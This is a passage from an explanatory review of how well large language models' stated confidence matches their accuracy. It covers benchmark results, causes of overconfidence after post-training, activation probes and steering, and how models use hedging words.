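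Individual models differed widely. On four of the six sets, o3 was underconfident by 3 to 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence in the HaluEval answers averaged 96%, although nearly half of them were false.

### Confidence that moves too little

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described in people in 1977. It is clear in the logic puzzles, which were easy for four models. Those four averaged 96% accuracy and 94% confidence, while the other seven averaged only 37% accuracy but still 78% confidence. Between the two groups, accuracy fell by 59 points and confidence by only 16.

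Michael and colleagues favour a simple explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so responds too weakly to difficulty. Suppose that confidence $c$ equals accuracy $a$ at some middling level $m$, but changes by only a fraction $b$ of any change in accuracy:

$$c = m + b(a - m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c - a = (1-b)(m-a)$$

If $b$ is less than 1, the system is overconfident when accuracy is below $m$ and underconfident when it is above. With $m$ at 70% and $b$ at one half, a set with 30% accuracy gets 50% confidence, and a set with 90% accuracy gets 80%.

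This explanation doesn't require a motive. A forecaster that judged difficulty poorly would show the same pattern even without the wish to think well of oneself that some psychologists use to explain human overconfidence. The explanation also implies that a model's average overconfidence depends on the questions chosen. Michael and colleagues accept that their nine points partly reflect how many hard questions they included, and a study made up mostly of reading comprehension would have found underconfidence.

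They don't think this explains everything. A model may lack a relevant fact without any sign that the fact is missing, so nothing lowers its confidence. This seems especially likely for facts that are rare in the training text.

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) tested four models on 6,000 questions each and compared the results to the human tendency for the least competent to overrate themselves most. Kimi K2 had 23% accuracy and 96% confidence, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 75% accuracy and 86% confidence. But if a model states nearly the same high confidence every time, its overconfidence must grow as its accuracy falls, so the comparison to people adds little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, at 81%, but with 99.5% confidence it was worse calibrated than Haiku, with an expected calibration error of 0.185 against 0.122.

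Some of the figures also look wrong. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a test with four options per question, where blind guessing would score about 25%, which suggests a fault in reading or grading its answers. The standard deviation given for Haiku's confidence is 41 points, but percentages that average 86 can't have a standard deviation above about 35.

### Predicting an age at death

The question sets are hard to compare because they differ in subject as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, a test of age-at-death predictions in which only the difficulty changes. A typical question is about an American man who has lived at least 25 years and allows a range of five years either side of the guess. Other questions vary the sex, the current age, or the range, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

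The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For each age $i$ and sex $s$, they give $q_i(s)$, the chance that a person who has reached that age will die at it. A person who has reached age $a$ then has a chance $S_i(a,s)$ of living to age $i$, and a guess $k$ has a chance $p$ of being within $r$ years of the truth:

$$S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr), \qquad p(k,r \mid a,s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

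For example, suppose a man has reached 98, and the chances of dying at 98, 99 and 100, for someone who reaches each age, are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. A guess that he will die at 99, give or take a year, would be right with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.40, or about 0.73. A well-calibrated model would state about 73% confidence in that guess.

Michael and colleagues originally planned to mark each guess right or wrong. They switched to scoring each guess by its exact probability of being right, which removes luck from the score. This also lets them measure difficulty without using any model's answers, because the tables show how likely the best possible guess is to be right, which is 56.8% on average. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%, so their guesses were nearly as good as the tables allow, but most of them misjudged how confident to be.

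At the narrowest range, one year either side, stated confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. A user who relied on the stated figure would expect about one guess in three to be right, but only about one in ten would be. At the widest range, confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the narrowest range to the widest, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46. Noise alone could explain part of the overconfidence at the narrowest range, because an estimate of a probability near 10% can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

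LifeEval resembles judgement from little information because the model is given only a person's sex and age. Even a skilled model can't predict the date of one person's death from these, so its confidence has to reflect how little they reveal. LifeEval is easier in one respect than most questions with thin evidence, because the question states the range, which indicates that a one-year target is hard to hit, while historical questions rarely include any sign of their difficulty.

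### Reasoning models and chat models

On LifeEval, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models. The two groups guessed ages about equally well, so the difference in ECE comes almost entirely from their confidence.

| Model | Type | True probability of its guesses | Confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope | Clear use of life tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
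| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 | 34.9% |
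| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 0.0% |

The hard-easy slope is the number of points by which overconfidence rises when the best achievable score falls by one point. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as the best achievable score, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change at all. Claude Haiku 3 was close to 1, with a stated confidence of about 80% whether the range was one year or twenty. The slope measures something the ECE can miss, since a model that always stated 53% would have an ECE near zero on LifeEval despite a slope of 1. The reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the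 chat models.

The chat models also rounded their figures more, much as people do. On LifeEval, 91.4% of their confidence figures were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. But rounding to the nearest 5% shifts a figure by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain Claude Haiku 3's average excess of 27 points.

Michael and colleagues' comparison can't establish that longer reasoning caused the better calibration, though they suggest that encouraging reflection and self-criticism might help. All five reasoning models date from 2025, while five of the six chat models date from 2024, so other improvements in training could explain the difference. The chat models also wrote a brief justification before answering.

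Another possible explanation is that some models remembered the life tables, and so were not working from thin evidence. The tables are public, and some models had probably seen them in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs that they were using specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in 22% of all responses, and in at least half of those from o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three best-calibrated models.

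The hard-easy effect persisted when the researchers kept only responses with no sign of the tables, but that left just 35 to 45 responses for each of those three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test of whether good calibration is possible without the tables, because it had 692 such responses, with an ECE of 0.037. This check would still not detect cases where a model recalled a value without writing down where it came from.

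### What is published for newer models

Michael and colleagues tested no models from 2026. Some calibration figures for newer models come from Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. Each model gives an answer and a confidence level, and another model grades the answer against the key.

Scale Labs reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead of ECE. The calculation squares the gap in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

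$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Large gaps therefore count for more, and the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE when both use the same bins. An RMS error of 38% is not directly comparable to the ECEs above.

The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale's May 2026 results for models from several developers. The last column below is each model's share of wrong answers, which is also the error it would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence every time.

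| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error at constant 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of these five, but its calibration error was close to that of a model that gives 100% confidence for every answer. Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration elsewhere on the leaderboard too. By late November 2026, Scale Labs listed a model with almost the same accuracy as Gemini, 46.5%, but a calibration error of only 20%. The most accurate entry, at 54.8%, had an error of 39%. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries, but does not report a calibration error for it.

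These errors are much lower than in early 2025, when the test appeared and every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80%. That April, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) already noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two models had markedly lower errors than their predecessors.

However, the way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates overconfidence, particularly for the earliest models. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it or, if it was multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, and a test made up only of those questions would show 80% confidence and no right answers. The bias should be weaker for later models, which were not used to select questions, but they may well find the same questions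 hard. Errors in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence, because some right answers are marked wrong. Scale Labs has removed errors that outside readers reported, and in September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, its partner on the test, released a corrected version of a separate, continually updated edition.

Some broader safety ratings also include calibration. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests, including miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. A model's place in the index is therefore weak evidence of its calibration.

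*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, provides more recent figures on abstention. Each model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

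Two of the leaders reached their scores differently. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. Combined with its net score, that implies about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% unanswered or partly answered. A user who can't check the answers may well prefer Gemini, even though it got fewer questions right.

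A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it answers very few questions. In September 2026, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. When the company launched the test, Grok 4 was the most accurate model, but Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

System cards, the reports developers publish about their models, can contain similar figures, such as the net score Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.6. But a net score tests calibration only at the 50% threshold. A model could answer every question it has a better than 50% chance of getting right, decline the rest, and still claim 99% confidence in answers that have a 60% chance of being right.

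In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the highest net score of any model, 33, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. Yet its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was 51%, slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.7's 47%. The two tests use different questions, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason not to treat a high net score as evidence of calibration. AA-Omniscience publishes no measure of stated confidence for Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, so its results can't show whether the answers these models give at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

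## How post-training raises a model's confidence in its own answers

All eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested had gone through post-training, so their results can't show whether that stage made the models overconfident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early before-and-after comparison of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI took the token probabilities of the options A, B, C and D as the model's confidence. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match on the same questions was much worse after post-training. Post-training also improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality, so a model can become more factual while becoming less well calibrated.

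OpenAI's comparison doesn't show which part of post-training made the model overconfident. Researchers have since proposed several causes, some with much better evidence than others.

### Prediction corrects overconfidence, but reward can create it

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a base model should be calibrated in the first place. Suppose that a base model often puts 70% of its probability on one of two possible answers, and that this answer is right only 60% of the time. In pretraining, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the average penalty from

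$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696 \quad\text{to}\quad -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673$$

so further training should make that correction. A reward for right answers has the opposite effect. If the model generates its favoured answer 60% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time, it is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. If it always generates the favoured answer, it is right in 60%. The reward therefore pushes the probability towards 100%, although the answer is no more likely to be true than before.

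Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this simple kind would improve its prediction score. They assume that real base models come close to that state, and support this with weaker proofs and over 650 experiments. In each experiment, they sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amounted to "Paris", the confidence was 70%. Nearly all the base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

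When base models reasoned in writing before answering mathematics questions, they lost their calibration and became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up a modest share of the 50 answers.

One study compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version also trained on example answers, and a version with additional training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, through direct preference optimization (DPO). Training on example answers uses the same kind of prediction score as pretraining. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training, rather than post-training in general, causes the miscalibration, but the comparison covered only one family of small models.

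### Do raters prefer assured answers?

Another explanation is that preference training rewards answers that sound confident. Developers often train a second model to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that these reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. A model trained on such scores would learn to sound confident. The bias may come from the raters, or it may arise when the reward model generalises from their choices. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether raters prefer the more confident of two equally correct answers.

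In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report results suggesting that biased reward models are only part of the explanation. They started with versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B that had been trained to follow instructions but had no preference training, and measured the models' stated confidence on two question sets. Standard reinforcement learning raised Llama's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.265 to 0.309 but lowered Mistral's from 0.273 to 0.182. They also tried Leng and colleagues' remedy, a reward model trained to penalise mismatches between confidence and correctness. This gave an ECE of 0.268 for Llama, better than with standard reinforcement learning, and 0.187 for Mistral, slightly worse.

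DPO trains directly on preference pairs, so a separate reward model can't be the cause of a DPO model's overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention an explanation that would also cover DPO, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. In preference collapse, training concentrates nearly all the probability on the preferred answer and ignores alternatives that might be correct. Developers may also discourage doubt directly. OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists excessive hedging on harmless requests as an undesirable behaviour.

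### Separating the training from the chat format

People usually interact with a post-trained model through a chat template, a set of hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Earlier studies tested post-trained models with this template and base models without it, so the format could have caused some of the difference between them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base models with a plain prompt, and their post-trained versions with both that same prompt and the template. Comparing the two models under the plain prompt shows the effect of post-training, and comparing the post-trained model with and without the template shows the effect of the format.

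They used six open models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Besides reading token probabilities, they asked the models for their confidence in three ways. For P(True), they asked whether an answer was correct and took the probability of the word "true". They also asked for a percentage, and for one of seven ratings from "very low" to "very high", which they spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Each model rated all four options of every MMLU question one at a time, including those it would not have chosen. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

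| Model and format | Token probability | P(True) | Percentage | Worded rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, chat template, answer shown as its own | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Post-trained, chat template, answer shown as the user's | not tested | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

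For token probabilities, post-training accounts for 0.131 of the total ECE increase of 0.158, and the chat template for the other 0.027. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the template. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. From base model to chat format, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't test base models with the template, so the 0.027 applies only to post-trained models.

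These ECEs cover all four options, not just the one the model chose. The token probabilities of the options can't add up to more than 1, so their average can't exceed 25%, the share of options that are correct. A high ECE for token probabilities therefore means that they are too extreme, with too much on the favoured option and too little on the rest. Percentages have no such limit, so a model could give 86% to every option. Its ECE would then be 0.61, about the same as the post-trained models' average in the chat format.

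### The same answer, shown as the user's

The last two rows of the table differ in who appears to have given the answer. The option is either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message, labelled as the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the resulting difference in confidence an "ownership bias". They repeated the comparison on open-ended MMLU questions, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

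| Way of asking | MMLU, four options | MMLU, open-ended | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | GPT-5.2 on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 16.5 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Worded rating | 26.8 | 19.6 | 13.5 | 10.9 | 22.2 |

The paper's abstract reports "up to 26% higher confidence". The figure is a difference in percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 76.8% would count as 26.8 points, not as a 54% relative increase. It is an average over the six open models for worded ratings on MMLU, so "up to" refers to the way of asking that produced the largest gap. For individual models, the gap in worded ratings ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama to 46.1 for the larger Qwen3.

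Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for worded ratings, without retraining. The post-trained models then had a lower ECE than their base versions for worded ratings, but their ECE for P(True) was still about twice that of the base versions.

Much of this improvement comes from a general drop in confidence. Since three of every four options are wrong, almost anything that makes a model less confident will reduce its ECE on this test. For percentages and worded ratings, ECE fell by almost as much as confidence did. The Brier score is a stricter check, because a model that gave every option 25% would score 0.1875. With the answer shown as the user's, the average Brier scores were 0.208, 0.352 and 0.181, so only the worded ratings did better than that baseline, and only slightly. There are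 signs of a real gain for some wrong answers, which received confidence close to zero when shown as the user's but up to 60% when shown as the model's own.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had a reason to give. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers. However, the user never claims to believe the answer, so this is a weak test of sycophancy. One prompt also asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so some of the gap may come from this wording rather than from the answer's position.

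Kim and Kang found a smaller effect without telling models whose answers they were rating. On average, a model rated its own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. This may simply be because a model finds an answer plausible if it would have given that answer anyway. That can't explain the gap Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, because they compared identical answers.

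Kim and Kang's main experiment is another reason to pay attention to prompt wording. They tested whether stated confidence or token probabilities better separated right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. The token score had an AUROC of 0.568 when they computed it after the bare question, but 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. By ECE, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

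Most of this shift came from the instruction to give a short guess. Moving the label "Answer:" from the user's turn to the assistant's only raised the AUROC lead of stated confidence from 0.134 to 0.153, but adding the instruction turned that lead into a deficit of 0.019. When the models chose among lettered options instead, the same signal always had the higher AUROC, so multiple-choice comparisons such as OpenAI's are probably less sensitive to the prompt. The shift was also weaker in base models. A confidence threshold that works for a post-trained model under one prompt may therefore fail under another.

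### Accuracy and confidence inside the model

A post-trained model that overstates its confidence might still contain a better estimate in its internal state. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for one by applying linear probes to activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to predict something, such as whether the model will answer correctly. Researchers choose the weights using questions with known results, then test the probe on new questions. The weights define the direction in the space of possible activations along which the prediction rises fastest.

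Miao and Ungar studied three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. In the Qwen base model, the accuracy probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. On test questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% in stated confidence.

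The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular too, so the result suggests the signals are largely unrelated rather than in conflict. Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

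That conclusion may be too strong. An accuracy probe is trained on an answer key, so it may detect features of hard questions, such as their topic, that the model doesn't use to judge its own answers. Stated confidence also carries information. Miao and Ungar describe a study by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, which found that it reflects more than token probabilities. In a model that forecasts events, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a probe and stated confidence ranked forecasts about equally well on the main test, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093, because the model overstated its higher probabilities. Events it gave a 93% chance happened 70% of the time. Simply correcting the stated probabilities could have closed much of that gap. On another question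 set, however, stated confidence fell to an AUROC of 0.587.

Because probes show only that a signal is present, researchers use steering to test whether a direction affects what a model writes. Steering means adding a chosen pattern of numbers, the direction, to the activations while the model generates text. Miao and Ungar prompted the models to express different levels of confidence about the same question, then subtracted the average activations in the low-confidence cases from those in the high-confidence cases. Adding the resulting direction raised Llama's average stated confidence on trivia questions from 48% to 88%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Directions from the base models also worked in their post-trained versions, so post-training had not erased them.

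Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". When they asked a model only to rate its chance of solving a problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they also asked it to solve the problem, the directions became opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. But the rating came before the solution, and Miao and Ungar took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The difference must therefore have come from the instruction to solve the problem, not from the reasoning. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that changing the instruction can greatly alter a confidence score.

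Finally, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The method requires access to the model's activations and a separate run to produce the confidence. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the same directions exist in much larger models.

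### A faithful report of a mistaken belief

Developers can also train a model to state a confidence that follows a signal from its own behaviour. Li and colleagues do this with a method called CogAlign. They describe the signal as the model's internal confidence, but they compute it from ten sampled answers, not from activations. Let $s$ be the share of the ten that are correct and $u$ the share that are abstentions. Let $H$ be the entropy of the remaining answers, which is 0 if they all agree and $\ln 10$ if there are ten different ones. The confidence that the model should state is

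$$c = \begin{cases} 0.25\,(1-u)\left(1-\dfrac{H}{\ln 10}\right) & \text{if } s = 0 \\[2ex] s + 0.25\,(1-s)\,\dfrac{H}{\ln 10} & \text{if } s > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $H$ covers only wrong answers if $s$ is 0, and both wrong answers and abstentions otherwise.

| Ten sampled answers | Share correct | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different wrong answers | 0% | 0% |
| The same wrong answer ten times | 0% | 25% |
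| Seven right, three with the same error | 70% | 70% |
| Seven right, three with different errors | 70% | 74% |

Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for stating a confidence close to the target, with a bonus for a correct answer. Damani and colleagues used similar calibration rewards, but their target depended on one answer instead of ten. Across six question sets and two models, average ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.064 and AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673.

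The trained model was still far too confident on some questions it couldn't answer. Li and colleagues selected questions on which all ten sampled answers were wrong and the errors varied widely, so the target confidence was at most 5%. The model's average confidence on these questions fell from 9.3 out of 10 before training to 5.4 afterwards.

The second row of the table shows a more basic problem. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a success rate of zero, but CogAlign trains it to state 25% confidence, because Li and colleagues interpret its consistency as a firm belief. The stated figure then reflects the model's behaviour more closely but is a worse estimate of whether the answer is right. Better calibration may also increase users' trust in answers that are still wrong, according to *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*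 (2026), which proposes a way to correct a post-trained model's confidence without changing the model.

Such signals are most useful for facts that are rare in the training text. If a model has never seen the name of a town's 1931 mayor, its ten guesses will probably differ, and low confidence is appropriate. But CogAlign and the accuracy probe, like the calibration rewards, need an answer key, so they are less useful for unsettled questions. Suppose a developer used 60 million as the key for the Roman Empire's peak population, and the model gave this figure all ten times because it was common in the training text. CogAlign would then train the model to state 100% confidence, although historians' estimates differ by tens of millions.

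## Hedging words and what readers make of them

Most chatbot answers don't include a confidence percentage, so any doubt has to show in the wording. A hedging word such as "probably" helps only if the model uses it for answers that are less certain and readers take it to mean roughly the same thing. Recent experiments cast doubt on both conditions.

### What a model's "probably" stands for

If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was nearly sure, readers could get used to that, even though people don't use the word that way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this kind of consistency: three from the Gemini family, three sizes of GPT-5, five sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama models. The 11 question sets covered trivia, science, reading and common misconceptions. The prompt told each model to hedge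 precisely, with at most one hedging word per sentence, so the results don't show how often models hedge without being asked.

To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence $s$, Liu and Cohan sampled 20 more answers to the same question. Another model then judged whether each new answer agreed with the sentence. The score $x_k$ is 0 if answer $k$ agrees, 1 if it contradicts the sentence, and 0.5 if neither applies:

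$$\text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} x_k$$

If 14 answers agree, four contradict and two do neither, the internal confidence is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. The internal confidence of a word $E$ is the average over the $S$ sentences in a question set that contain it:

$$C(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \text{conf}(s)$$

Liu and Cohan left out words that a model used fewer than ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate category. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-32B.

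| Word | SimpleQA (short facts) | PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | MMLU (57 subjects) | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

In most of these sets, the model's internal confidence is sensibly higher with "probably" than with "possibly". But the levels vary so much between sets that "possibly" on a science question goes with higher internal confidence than "probably" on an obscure fact. A reader who learned how much confidence "possibly" indicates in one subject would be misled in another.

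Liu and Cohan estimated the internal confidence behind each hedging word on one batch of questions, then measured how far that estimate was from the internal confidence of individual sentences in a new batch. Averaged over the 13 models, the error was 0.12 when the new questions came from the same set and 0.20 when they came from a different one. Qwen3-32B was one of the more stable models, with its error rising only from 0.11 to 0.13, while GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Larger models within a family were generally more stable.

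The models were not better at telling the words apart. On SelfAware, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, six common hedging words in Qwen3-32B's answers all averaged between 0.88 and 0.92. The models distinguish most reliably between hedging and not hedging at all. With unhedged sentences included, the ranking of Qwen3-32B's words in one question set had an average correlation of 0.88 with their ranking in another. Without those sentences, the correlation fell to 0.27, and for Gemini 3 Flash it fell from 0.76 to 0.03. Removing the most extreme category would lower almost any such correlation, but a value near zero means that the order of the hedging words in one set does not predict their order in another.

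Liu and Cohan also told four of the models that they had "excellent self-awareness" of their confidence, which made the words harder to distinguish. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of the words' averages, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

Some models barely respond to these words even in their input. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into factual statements, as in "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan", and examined the probabilities that models assigned to the resulting sentences. The added word had little effect on smaller models and some effect on larger ones, which had up to 12 billion parameters. A model that barely responds to "possibly" in its input is unlikely to use the word precisely in its output.

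### Matching the model or matching the truth

Liu and Cohan measure a model's internal confidence by the consistency of its answers. A hedging word can match that consistency and still mislead readers, or fail to match it and still be good advice. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", with an internal confidence of 1.00. "Uncertain" did not reflect the model's consistency, but it was a useful warning, because Vujović, a handball player, was born in Cetinje, Montenegro. The same model, also with an internal confidence of 1.00, wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, a hedge that neither its consistency nor the facts justified.

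The opposite case, in which a model is consistently wrong, is more dangerous. If a model gives the same wrong surname for a town's 1931 mayor every time, the word "certainly" would match its internal confidence but mislead readers.

The measure could overstate the internal confidence of weak hedges, because some hedged sentences assert so little that hardly any answer could contradict them. One example is Qwen3-32B's output that "Pen" may refer to a specific book.

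Hedging words do carry some information about accuracy. For each word, Liu and Cohan compared the word's internal confidence on different question sets with the model's accuracy on those sets. The average correlation was above 0.6 for seven of the 13 models, so the words tend to stand for higher confidence on easier sets. A model may use "possibly" for the answers it is least sure of in each set, however sure of them it is in absolute terms. If so, a reader who sees a single answer can't tell how much confidence the word stands for.

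In a 2023 survey that Liu and Cohan use for comparison, the median reader took both "probably" and "likely" to mean a 70% chance, and the middle half of the readings of "probably" ran from 60% to 75%. Qwen3-32B's internal confidence is close to these readings when it writes "probably" about an obscure fact, but far higher when it uses the word on a science question.

### The confidence that readers supply

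If an answer contains no hedge, readers have to infer how sure the model is, and they seem to attribute more confidence to a machine than to a person. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on this. In the first, 113 participants practised choosing which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another person and a robot do the same task, and rated how confident each seemed in every choice, from 0 to 100.

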